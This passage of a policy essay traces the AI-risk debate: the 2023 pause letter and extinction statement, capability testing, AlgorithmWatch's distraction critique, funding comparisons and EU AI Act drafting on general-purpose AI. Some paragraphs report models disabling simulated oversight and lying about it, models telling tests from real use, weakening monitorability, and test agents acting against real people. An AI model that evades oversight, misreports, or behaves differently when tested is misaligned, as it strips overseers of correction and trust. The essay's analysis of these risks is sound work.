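A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, helps distinguish the two arguments. It compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second war is worse by 80 million deaths, or about 1%, if only living people count, but if future generations count too, nearly all of the loss comes from killing that last 1%. Someone who treats extinction as a separate kind of harm must therefore be relying on more than the number of people alive today.

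### The two public statements of 2023

The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2023). In March 2023 the institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter that made the catastrophic-risk framing front-page news. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

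Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared, independently audited safety rules that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks, and liability for harm caused by AI. Several of these requests would fit easily into a rights group's programme. The pause was narrower than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research, and products already on the market, could continue.

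The letter has 31,810 signatures. Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first to sign, and the Future of Life Institute also advertised the support of Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists. The leading labs did not pause, but the idea has since returned in a milder form. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by six weeks and asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models are used to help build their successors.

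Critics quoted in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* traced the letter to longtermism. Many of its supporters accept longtermism, which may well explain why they signed, but the letter's argument does not depend on it. The letter's questions about propaganda, jobs and loss of control concern people alive now, and it contains no estimate of future lives.

The second statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was published on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call for a pause or a law. According to the Center, the aim was to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks.

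This brought in people who had not signed the pause letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI had criticised that letter for lacking technical detail, but he signed the new statement, which contained no technical detail. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also signed it. Bengio signed both the letter and the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed the statement.

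Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that executives liked a text that made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do with it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave a simpler reason for keeping the text short, which was that people might object to small details in a longer one. Either way, the signatures are good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously in 2023, but they don't reliably show which remedies those experts would have accepted.

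A week later, the Center for AI Safety itself went further in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, listing bias and misinformation among the other risks of AI. It also backed two proposals from the AI Now Institute, which takes the accountability approach. These would make developers liable for harm and let people override automated decisions.

### Evidence that exists before the harm

Legislators could do little with the extinction statement, because a law needs something an inspector can check. The catastrophic-risk community responded by examining the model itself, which also avoids the difficulty rights groups face when nobody has used a new model yet.

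The simplest check is "compute", the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. The AI Act contains a compute threshold, which regulators can use to choose the few models to examine first, although crossing it does not show that a model is dangerous. Compute has become a less reliable measure, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it calculate for longer before it answers.

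Capability tests provide more direct evidence. Evaluators start from a scenario, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and identify a step at which most attackers would fail. They then test whether the model helps with that step and compare its performance with human experts' performance. Evaluators can do this before anyone has been harmed and without knowing which products other companies will build on the model.

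A test is of little use unless someone has decided how to respond to a bad result. Companies do this in safety frameworks, which commit them to specific safeguards if a model reaches a given level of capability. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. That year, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

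In those cases, uncertainty counted against the developer, whereas it counted against the benefit claimant who needed the welfare office's own figures to prove discrimination. But companies write their own frameworks, and most of the commitments are voluntary.

Governments have begun to use the same method. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to selected partners before its public release in July 2026 because the US government wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by mid-August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but was keeping the text secret. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether its standards are strict or whether officials apply them evenly.

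### What the tests had found by late 2026

The evidence is strongest for misuse. Bengio and more than 100 other experts reviewed research published before December 2025 and found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software, and the experts could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

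The British government's AI Security Institute has done some of the most extensive testing of AI in biology and chemistry. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems. The best of them far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of both subjects, and every model had weaknesses in its safeguards, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). It is harder to establish how much the practical difficulty of making a weapon still holds people back.

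When assessing the risk of losing control of an AI system, Bengio and colleagues distinguish between what the system can do, whether it tends to act against people's intentions, and what its surroundings allow it to do. A model with access to a power grid or to cloud computing could do more damage than the same model answering customers' questions. Rights groups had made much the same point about the AI Act's risk tiers.

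In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. They reported early signs of these abilities in laboratories, where some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. They also cited a finding by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, task length grows roughly elevenfold in two years, so a reassuring finding about autonomy soon goes out of date.

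Later British evidence is less reassuring. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that recent progress had outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks were now appearing while companies were still developing a model. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent misbehaving were weakening, some faster than expected.

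Testing has also become hazardous. The AI Security Institute halted its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, and resumed most of its testing only after tightening security, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Odds that nobody can check

None of these tests gives the probability needed to calculate expected harm. Bostrom acknowledged that estimates of existential risk rely heavily on subjective judgement. Shulman and Thornley acknowledged that no event has ever killed 5 billion people, so there is no past frequency to consult. SCHUFA can check its credit scores, which are also forecasts, by counting how many people with a given score later failed to pay. No one can check a 10% chance of extinction this way. Shulman and Thornley also report that machine-learning researchers' answers in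 an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes to the questions.

Bostrom replies that ignorance is no reason to feel safe. A cave is dangerous to enter if you can't tell whether a lion lives there, even if it turns out to be empty. A very low estimate may also be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such analyses contains a serious error, and the true risk in those cases is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original estimate. This is a good reason to distrust very low estimates, but it applies to any poorly understood danger, so it doesn't show how much attention AI deserves compared with the others.

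Shulman and Thornley can justify their pandemic measures by pointing out that outbreaks as damaging as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, but AI has no comparable record.

Capability tests can also miss dangerous abilities, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. A model that fails at a dangerous task in testing may do better after release, so failure is weaker evidence about its abilities than success. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is still too little evidence to tell whether models' current abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control.

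Some dangers come from how companies and institutions use AI, and can arise even when every model involved passes its tests. In its 2023 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety argued that competition favours companies that replace workers with AI, and that people could lose power as a result, even though society would be better off if AI made them more productive. Similarly, a welfare office's software could pass its tests while staff gradually stop questioning its recommendations. Someone has to study the office over several years to notice this change, as journalists and rights groups do.

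Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because a United Nations panel would be assessing broader concerns. They left out bias and privacy, which the previous edition had included, but covered jobs and people's tendency to trust automated advice too readily.

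## Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and privacy from their 2026 report to concentrate on the most capable models. AlgorithmWatch had objected to this kind of choice a few months earlier, in a September 2025 position paper. In that paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that talk of superintelligence takes attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. The paper mainly criticizes longtermism and effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.

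Loi, Müller and Spielkamp concede more than their title suggests. They say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, agree that future people matter, and are willing to borrow forecasting methods from other fields. In a footnote, they even call it appropriate that AI companies prioritize testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. This settles much of the dispute over misuse, so the remaining disagreement is about loss of control and the reasoning for prioritizing it above everything else.

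### Treating superintelligence as inevitable

Technological determinism is the belief that technology follows a fixed course whatever people decide. Loi and colleagues see it in Sam Altman's declaration that OpenAI knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with general cognitive abilities like a person's. They also see it in an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who argue that business can go on as usual only if several current trends in AI stop. Loi and colleagues say that once legislators accept that AGI is coming, they stop asking which systems a society wants and who should build them, and ask only how to align the machines with human values.

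The charge fits Altman, whose company gains if everyone thinks its product is unavoidable, but it doesn't fit people who want development to stop. The article cited as an example of gloomy determinism is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, and its headline calls for shutting AI development down. That demand would make little sense if he believed governments couldn't stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is also conditional, and a forecast can be accurate without implying that people shouldn't try to prevent the harm it predicts.

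A narrower and more defensible complaint is that research on aligning superintelligence prepares for a decision that a few companies are making for everyone. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, complained in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the public had almost no say over which models companies build.

The position paper also calls superintelligence hypothetical and its arrival speculative. *Humanity in the Age of AI* went further, concluding at the end of 2025 that none of the prerequisites for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence had appeared, though it allowed that progress might speed up later. Within two months, Bengio and colleagues reported early signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control, and by autumn 2026 AI agents had acted against real people during a British cyber test. None of this amounts to superintelligence,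 but legislators can now base their worry about losing control of AI on incidents, whereas in 2023 the case rested almost entirely on argument.

### Numbers for events that have never happened

Loi and colleagues call their second charge "false precision". Estimates of the probability of AGI by a given year come from expert opinion, not from repeated trials like coin flips. Loi and colleagues argue that multiplying such a guess by an enormous number of future lives gives a result that looks scientific and can outweigh any concern about people alive today.

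The first half of this argument is correct, and Bostrom and other defenders of such estimates largely admit it. But officials still need a probability. An agency that ignores a risk because nobody can measure it is implicitly guessing that the risk is close to zero. Disagreement among its advisers doesn't justify that guess. Suppose they put the chance of a disaster anywhere between 0.1% and 5%. Some precautions will be justified even at 0.1%, and the agency can take those now. Others are justified only near 5%, and for those it should wait for better evidence or fund research to find it.

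*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies similarly to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argues that such dismissals overlook how risk management works, and asks why people shouldn't care about present risks, future risks, and the connections between them.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also object to multiplying the harm of a catastrophe by its probability. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Infinity times any probability above zero is still infinity, so the argument holds however unlikely the harm is. They point out that governments don't reason this way about asteroids. A large impact could wipe people out, and large impacts have happened before, but states spend little on preventing one because the chance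 is low and climate change is more pressing.

This works against infinite stakes, and fairly well against huge finite ones attached to minuscule probabilities. It is much weaker against a calculation that counts only people alive today, which Shulman and Thornley showed can justify substantial spending. The position paper's own example is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and few governments would ignore a 1% chance of losing their whole population. To resist that, a critic has to say that the true probability is far lower. Richards and colleagues do say so, but this is the kind of subjective estimate that AlgorithmWatch distrusts.

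Loi and colleagues add that longtermists may prefer risks that are easy to model. They describe another route to collapse, in which human rights violations erode democracy, and the weakened democracy can't coordinate and so fails to deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster from misaligned AI, and say longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that the claim needs empirical research. Like the argument for loss of control, theirs depends on several steps, and each one lowers the overall probability.

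Researchers had already considered such chains. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued three years earlier that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse, and proposed specific mechanisms. The paper shows that someone who cares only about existential risk can have a reason to care about disinformation and surveillance, though one paper doesn't prove that the field gives the idea enough attention.

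### Rights that do not add up

Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, so a policy to prevent it can look free of politics. Loi and colleagues call this an "illusion of neutrality". A calculation can include the number of people who might die, but there is no obvious way to include dignity or justice, and things that are hard to quantify tend to be left out. On a rights-based view, a basic right limits what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. For example, an authority may not knowingly accuse innocent parents of fraud, even if doing so would save a lot of money.

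The point is sound, and it affects safety policy. If enough lives were at stake, an expected-value calculation could justify monitoring every researcher's private messages to catch the one person designing a virus. Someone who treats privacy as a right could reject such monitoring, or at least demand a court order and evidence against a named person.

Limits of this kind rule out certain means, but they don't determine how a regulator should divide fifty inspectors between hiring software and biological misuse, because neither assignment violates anyone's rights. The EU Charter protects both the right to life and the right to non-discrimination, so a lawyer with no interest in future generations could still assign most of the inspectors to biological misuse. She would have to use numbers to compare how many people each danger threatens and how badly.

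The paper's most far-reaching claim builds on the other three. According to the paper, near-term and long-term work could in theory help each other, but "one framework is designed to override the other". The paper argues that if preventing extinction has overwhelming expected value, no present harm can outweigh it, and genuine dialogue is impossible until longtermists change their method.

This criticism is roughly right about the strictest longtermists, but most public concern about catastrophe doesn't depend on their arithmetic. The pause letter didn't use it, and anyone who expects to be alive in 2040 has an ordinary reason to care whether people keep control of AI. There has also been dialogue, and the Future of Life Institute's longtermist supporters did not have to renounce anything before the institute signed the 2021 statement on fundamental rights that AlgorithmWatch helped to write.

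AlgorithmWatch's defenders can answer that signing takes little effort, and that organisations show their priorities by how they spend their money and their time with legislators. They can also ask that concern about catastrophe be proportionate to the strength of the arguments for it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the argument that AI systems will seek power, which it calls one of the two central arguments for existential risk from AI. It cites the British government's 2023 summit and the more than $600 million received by the Future of Life Institute as signs of how much concern has grown, and says that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument. One can accept that demand without assuming that the risk is zero.

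### The distraction argument

Before the AlgorithmWatch paper, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They accused AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to steer regulators toward imaginary scenarios while wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing and health care continued. AlgorithmWatch adds that companies have a motive, because they lose nothing by worrying about superintelligence. Either the technology stays under control and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter.

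Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, turned the popular versions into a formal argument. According to this argument, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms through four effects: it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn the conversation to the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, the researchers asked whether it had occurred, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

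They found little support. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success explains this growth better than fear of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy debates about their own industries, and those in tobacco and energy did it by playing down risks. California's governor had signed several laws against deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. The veto also counts against the motive AlgorithmWatch suggests, since rules against catastrophe can evidently cost companies money.

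Swoboda and colleagues still accept that some distraction is possible. Company executives who campaign for self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms, and so could a debate entirely about future systems. Priorities can also conflict. Someone worried about discrimination may want developers to remove biased material from their training data, while someone worried about loss of control may think this achieves nothing.

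Their test is stricter on the distraction argument than necessary. Talk of extinction could do damage by strengthening an effect that ChatGPT had started. Attention to present harms could also grow every year and still be lower than it would have been without that talk. Richards and colleagues argue more generally that governments pass a limited number of laws a year, that researchers have limited time, and that anyone who calls extinction a "global priority" is asking for some of both.

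Their better argument is that a rule designed for one danger can make another worse. If the fear is an autonomous AI that nobody can recall, it makes sense to stop developers from publishing their models for anyone to download. But the same restriction may make models harder for outsiders to examine and leave the market to a few large companies. Legislators would have to choose between these dangers even if they had unlimited time for both.

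Brauner and Chan reply that both kinds of harm often have the same causes. Their best example is an American health system that used software to direct extra care to the patients who needed it most. The software measured need by past spending, and because less money had been spent on Black patients, it ranked them as less needy than they were. This discrimination arose because the developers had given the software a different goal from the one they had in mind, which is also the first step in the argument for loss of control. Their other example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is weaker because harsh repayment rules and officials' decisions caused much of the harm.

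The dispute is also somewhat circular. Whether catastrophe deserves the attention it gets, or any at all, depends on how likely it is, and people on both sides have usually made up their minds about that before they argue over whether the attention is a distraction.

### Three survey experiments

Whether worry about catastrophe displaces worry about present harms is partly an empirical question, which Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested on members of the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to cherry-pick results.

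Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

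| Effect of reading about existential risk, compared with the control group | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
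| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance levels in the table are corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. If the distraction argument were true of individuals, the figures in the lower three rows should be negative, but only one is. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected P-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the drop. A rough calculation from its published figures gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

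Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which suggests that many of them didn't take "existential" literally.

Survey respondents can also rate both dangers highly without choosing between them, while an official with one free afternoon has to choose which meeting to attend. Reading five headlines in one sitting is a weak substitute for years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, takes the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented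 harms less visible.

### Attention and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues argued that present harms were not being crowded out, relying largely on a late-2023 analysis that compared the months before and after the two public statements on AI risk. The analysis used five lines of evidence.

The first was policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. But at the British AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk were about catastrophic dangers. Swoboda and colleagues consider that focus natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit spends little time on local air pollution.

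The second strand was Google searches. People searched for critics such as Bender and organisations such as the AI Now Institute about as often as before, or more often. In a statistical model, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in copyright fell by the same amount. For most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. These estimates depend on the assumption that no hidden factor drove several kinds of interest at once, which is hard to believe in a year when AI was constantly in the news.

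Third, critics who focused on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Fourth, the Ford and MacArthur foundations kept funding groups such as the Distributed AI Research Institute, and ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Fifth, the author drew a comparison with environmentalism, where concern about future climate change hasn't obviously stopped rich countries from cleaning up their air. The author thought this comparison was inconclusive, because air quality might have improved even faster without that concern.

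Each piece of evidence is weak. The funding data is all American. The analysis ended only months after the two statements, but a foundation can take longer than that to change course. Together, the findings suggest there was no sudden collapse of interest in present harms, as some critics' language in 2023 implied. We can't tell from them what legislators would have done with the time they spent on extinction, or what foundations would have funded if nobody had mentioned it. Finding out would require examining drafts, diaries and rejected grant applications.

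### Money and access

AlgorithmWatch's complaint about resources is easier to check. Loi and colleagues say that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources", and cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed to AI safety research. A rough European comparison could draw on the Future of Life Institute's entry in Germany's official lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), AlgorithmWatch's entry in the same register, and the accounts in EDRi's annual report (EDRi, 2026).

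| 2025 | Future of Life Institute | AlgorithmWatch | EDRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | €38.5 million in gifts | €1.9 million in gifts, €0.4 million from the German government | €2.5 million in total income |
| Largest funder | Lightcone Foundation, nearly all of it | German federal ministry, €0.4 million | Vodafone Germany, €250,000 |
| Lobbying or advocacy | €0 declared for Germany | €30,001–40,000 declared for Germany | €670,410 on advocacy |

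The Future of Life Institute received about sixteen times as much money as AlgorithmWatch. The gap in working budgets is smaller, because the institute gave out $26.7 million of the $46.2 million it spent in 2025 as grants. At least one of these grants, according to its *2025 Grants*, supports a project on the relationship between large technology companies and governments, which is close to AlgorithmWatch's concerns. The institute also works worldwide, and EDRi's accounts leave out the budgets of its member organisations.

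The lobbying figures are less informative than they look. The institute declares no lobbying costs in Germany, yet its entry lists three people who lobby for it and mentions meetings with members of the Bundestag. There is no good comparison at EU level because non-commercial organisations have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021. LobbyFacts, which republishes data from the EU's transparency register, does show that The Future Society had the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists and seven high-level meetings at the European Commission as of September 2024.

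AlgorithmWatch's main example of access comes from the United States, where an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Europe has a small equivalent in the EU Tech Policy Fellowship run by Training for Good, for which Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $461,069. Such programmes create a channel for influence, but AlgorithmWatch doesn't identify a decision that came out differently because of the adviser, which it would need to do to show that one concern had displaced another.

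Unequal funding also does not show that one side took the other's money. A donor who gives tens of millions to prevent extinction might otherwise have given it to malaria research, or kept it. EDRi describes serious funding shortfalls for civil society in 2025, but attributes them to geopolitical and other global changes. Its own finances stayed stable, and it more than doubled the grants it passes on to members and partners, from €85,300 to over €200,000.

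Both communities are small next to the companies they want to regulate. According to LobbyControl (2026), a German transparency group, 173 companies and industry associations declare a combined €381.75 million a year for lobbying the EU. Daniel Freund (2026), a German member of the European Parliament, writes that the technology sector accounts for €73 million of this, but that count excludes anyone who spends less than €1 million. An earlier count, in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), put the digital industry's spending at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. EDRi's advocacy budget is less than 0.5% of that.

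## How general-purpose AI entered the draft law

Comparing successive drafts of a law with what each group had asked for gives better evidence of lobbying's effect than spending figures, which cannot show whether the law changed as a result. The rules on general-purpose AI are a good case for this comparison. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained none, while Parliament's version of June 2023 devoted a long article to them. Groups from both communities campaigned for the change, some of them in a joint letter in October 2022.

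### A law built on intended purpose

The Commission modelled the Act on product-safety law, under which a manufacturer's duties depend on what the product is for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer must follow one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams.

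In the proposed Act, a system's "intended purpose" was the use its provider had in mind, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This purpose determined whether the system was high-risk and how strict some of the duties were. For example, Article 15 required a level of accuracy appropriate to the purpose, so a system for examining visa applications might need to be more accurate than an app that recognises songs.

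GPT-3, one of the best language models of its time, came out in June 2020, ten months before the 2021 proposal, and had no single purpose. Under the proposal, the supermarket's CV-sorting tool from the earlier example would have been high-risk, and the software firm that built it would have had to check its data, accuracy and risks. The company behind the underlying language model would have had no such duties, even if its model made the tool biased against women.

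Boine and Rolnick trace the gap to the debates of the preceding years. The Commission had settled on its approach in a February 2020 policy paper, when the best-known AI scandals concerned fairly simple statistical software. One of the paper's few concrete examples of harm was racial bias in tools that predict who will reoffend. If they are right, the gap was partly a side effect of the accountability framing's success, because the Commission had listened to the people who documented unfair decisions and wrote a law about software that helps make decisions.

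### From exemption to partial duties

The Council presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the government holding it drafts compromises for the others to discuss. Slovenia held the presidency in late 2021. Its progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), pointed out that a company whose general-purpose technology is used in someone else's product may have little or no influence over whether that product complies with the law.

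Slovenia therefore proposed turning the gap into an explicit exemption. Under a new Article 52a, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the Act. The accompanying recital, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), stated that these systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Anyone who gave such a system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would count as the provider and take on the provider's duties. In the hiring example, the software firm would still have carried those duties alone.

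The Future of Life Institute (FLI), by contrast, proposed covering general-purpose systems by default in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022). FLI defined these systems by what they can do, because they have many purposes, including some their developers never intended. In its example, software that spots skin cancer and software that spots potholes each have one purpose, while a system that can do both has two.

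FLI asked that developers be required to meet Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, in full and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks after release, enter their systems in a public EU database and have an outside body check them before sale. A company that adapted a system could become a provider alongside the original developer.

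FLI's president, Max Tegmark, made the same case by video link at a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, compared these models to chemicals, whose makers bear responsibility even when they don't know how customers will use them. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reports that Sarah Chander of EDRi "concurred", but the remarks it quotes from her are about organisations that use high-risk AI. EDRi thought these organisations should publish a fundamental rights impact assessment before each use. This demand is compatible with FLI's but different from it, and it matches what rights groups had emphasised in their November 2021 statement.

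France took over the presidency in January 2022. In May, it replaced the Slovenian article with Articles 4a to 4c, set out in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). Because a general-purpose system has no specific intended purpose, companies and regulators were to read "intended purpose" as its possible use in a high-risk area. A model that could sort CVs would have to meet most of the requirements for high-risk systems even if its developer had never considered that use. The developer would have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, document the system, give customers information about it, and make it accurate and secure. It would also have to cooperate with companies that built high-risk products on the system. France left out requirements for automatic logging and human oversight, which are hard to apply before anyone has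 decided how to use a model.

The draft eased the requirements on developers in three ways. They could assess their own compliance, without an outside body. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt, however powerful their models. Under Article 4c, a developer could also avoid the new requirements by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in the instructions. It had to make the exclusion in good faith, could not rely on it if it had good reason to expect misuse, and had to act against misuse that showed up as a statistically significant trend. Even with these conditions, an exclusion could have returned the provider's duties to the software firm.

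### Two letters in the autumn of 2022

Technology companies opposed even this version. Google's vice-president Marian Croak had argued in April that general-purpose models should not have to follow the high-risk rules, and Microsoft saw no need for a separate section on such models, according to DataEthics' *Corporate Europe US Big Tech lobbied against generative AI as high risk*. On 27 September, ten industry associations led by the software lobby BSA (2022) urged the EU institutions to reject the proposals. They said that covering general-purpose AI would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, impose retroactive and virtually impossible duties on low-risk AI, severely affect open-source development, and slow AI adoption in Europe.

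The first of these objections has some force. The Commission had promised to regulate risky uses and leave the rest alone. France limited its rules to systems that could serve a high-risk use, but almost any capable language model could. A developer whose customers used its model only to write advertisements would have had to prepare for its use in hiring and border control, or rely on the exclusion in Article 4c.

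Ten non-profit organisations sent members of the European Parliament the opposite advice on 25 October. The signatories of their letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), included Access Now, Bits of Freedom, Electronic Frontier Norway, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, EDRi, Homo Digitalis, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Panoptykon. The other two signatories, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, came from the catastrophic-risk community.

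They argued that several hundred products can depend on one general-purpose system, so a flaw in it spreads to all of them. The companies that build those products usually have no control over the model, don't know how it was designed, and couldn't make sense of its vast data even with access. The developers are few, and they have the money and expertise, so each party's duties should match its control, resources and abilities. Developers would meet all the requirements for high-risk systems before release, however they distributed the model. Users would remain responsible for human oversight and for extra testing in their own setting, especially where the developer could not have foreseen the use.

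Suppose 300 firms build products on a model that associates Muslim names with violence. If the developer finds and corrects the association, all 300 products improve. If the duty falls on the firms, each has to discover the problem for itself, and most can only work around it, for instance by filtering the model's output. Correcting the model takes less work overall and also protects people who deal with firms that never test anything.

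The signatories overstated one step of their argument when they wrote that any failure in the underlying system "will be present in the downstream uses". A flaw in how a model writes about religion, for example, may never appear in a tool that checks invoices. The Future of Life Institute's own paper from that May, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), had made the weaker and more accurate claim that a single failure "could affect" hundreds of applications.

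The signatories' proposal would also have been difficult to apply. They wanted developers to meet the high-risk requirements in full, but these included human oversight, which the signatories then assigned to users. The requirements also included Article 15, which called for accuracy appropriate to a system's purpose. A developer whose system had no specific purpose would still have needed something like the French rule of interpretation to know what level of accuracy was sufficient.

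Industry accepted the letter's principle. In *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (Morrison, 2022), BSA's Matteo Quattrocchi said that duties should go to the companies "best placed" to meet them. The two sides disagreed about which companies those were. The non-profits had the better case on bias in the model itself, since a customer can seldom remove it, but industry had the better case on employers who let the software reject applicants with no human review, since no developer can prevent that from a distance.

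The harms in the letter would have been familiar to any rights group: extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, anti-Muslim bias and leaked personal data. It closes with a request for protection from "manipulative, biased or discriminatory systems". It doesn't mention extinction, engineered viruses or loss of control. But it does describe a clear trend toward "more general and capable systems" with great potential for harm, and a reader worried about catastrophe could take that to include much worse harms than those listed.

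### The Council postpones the details

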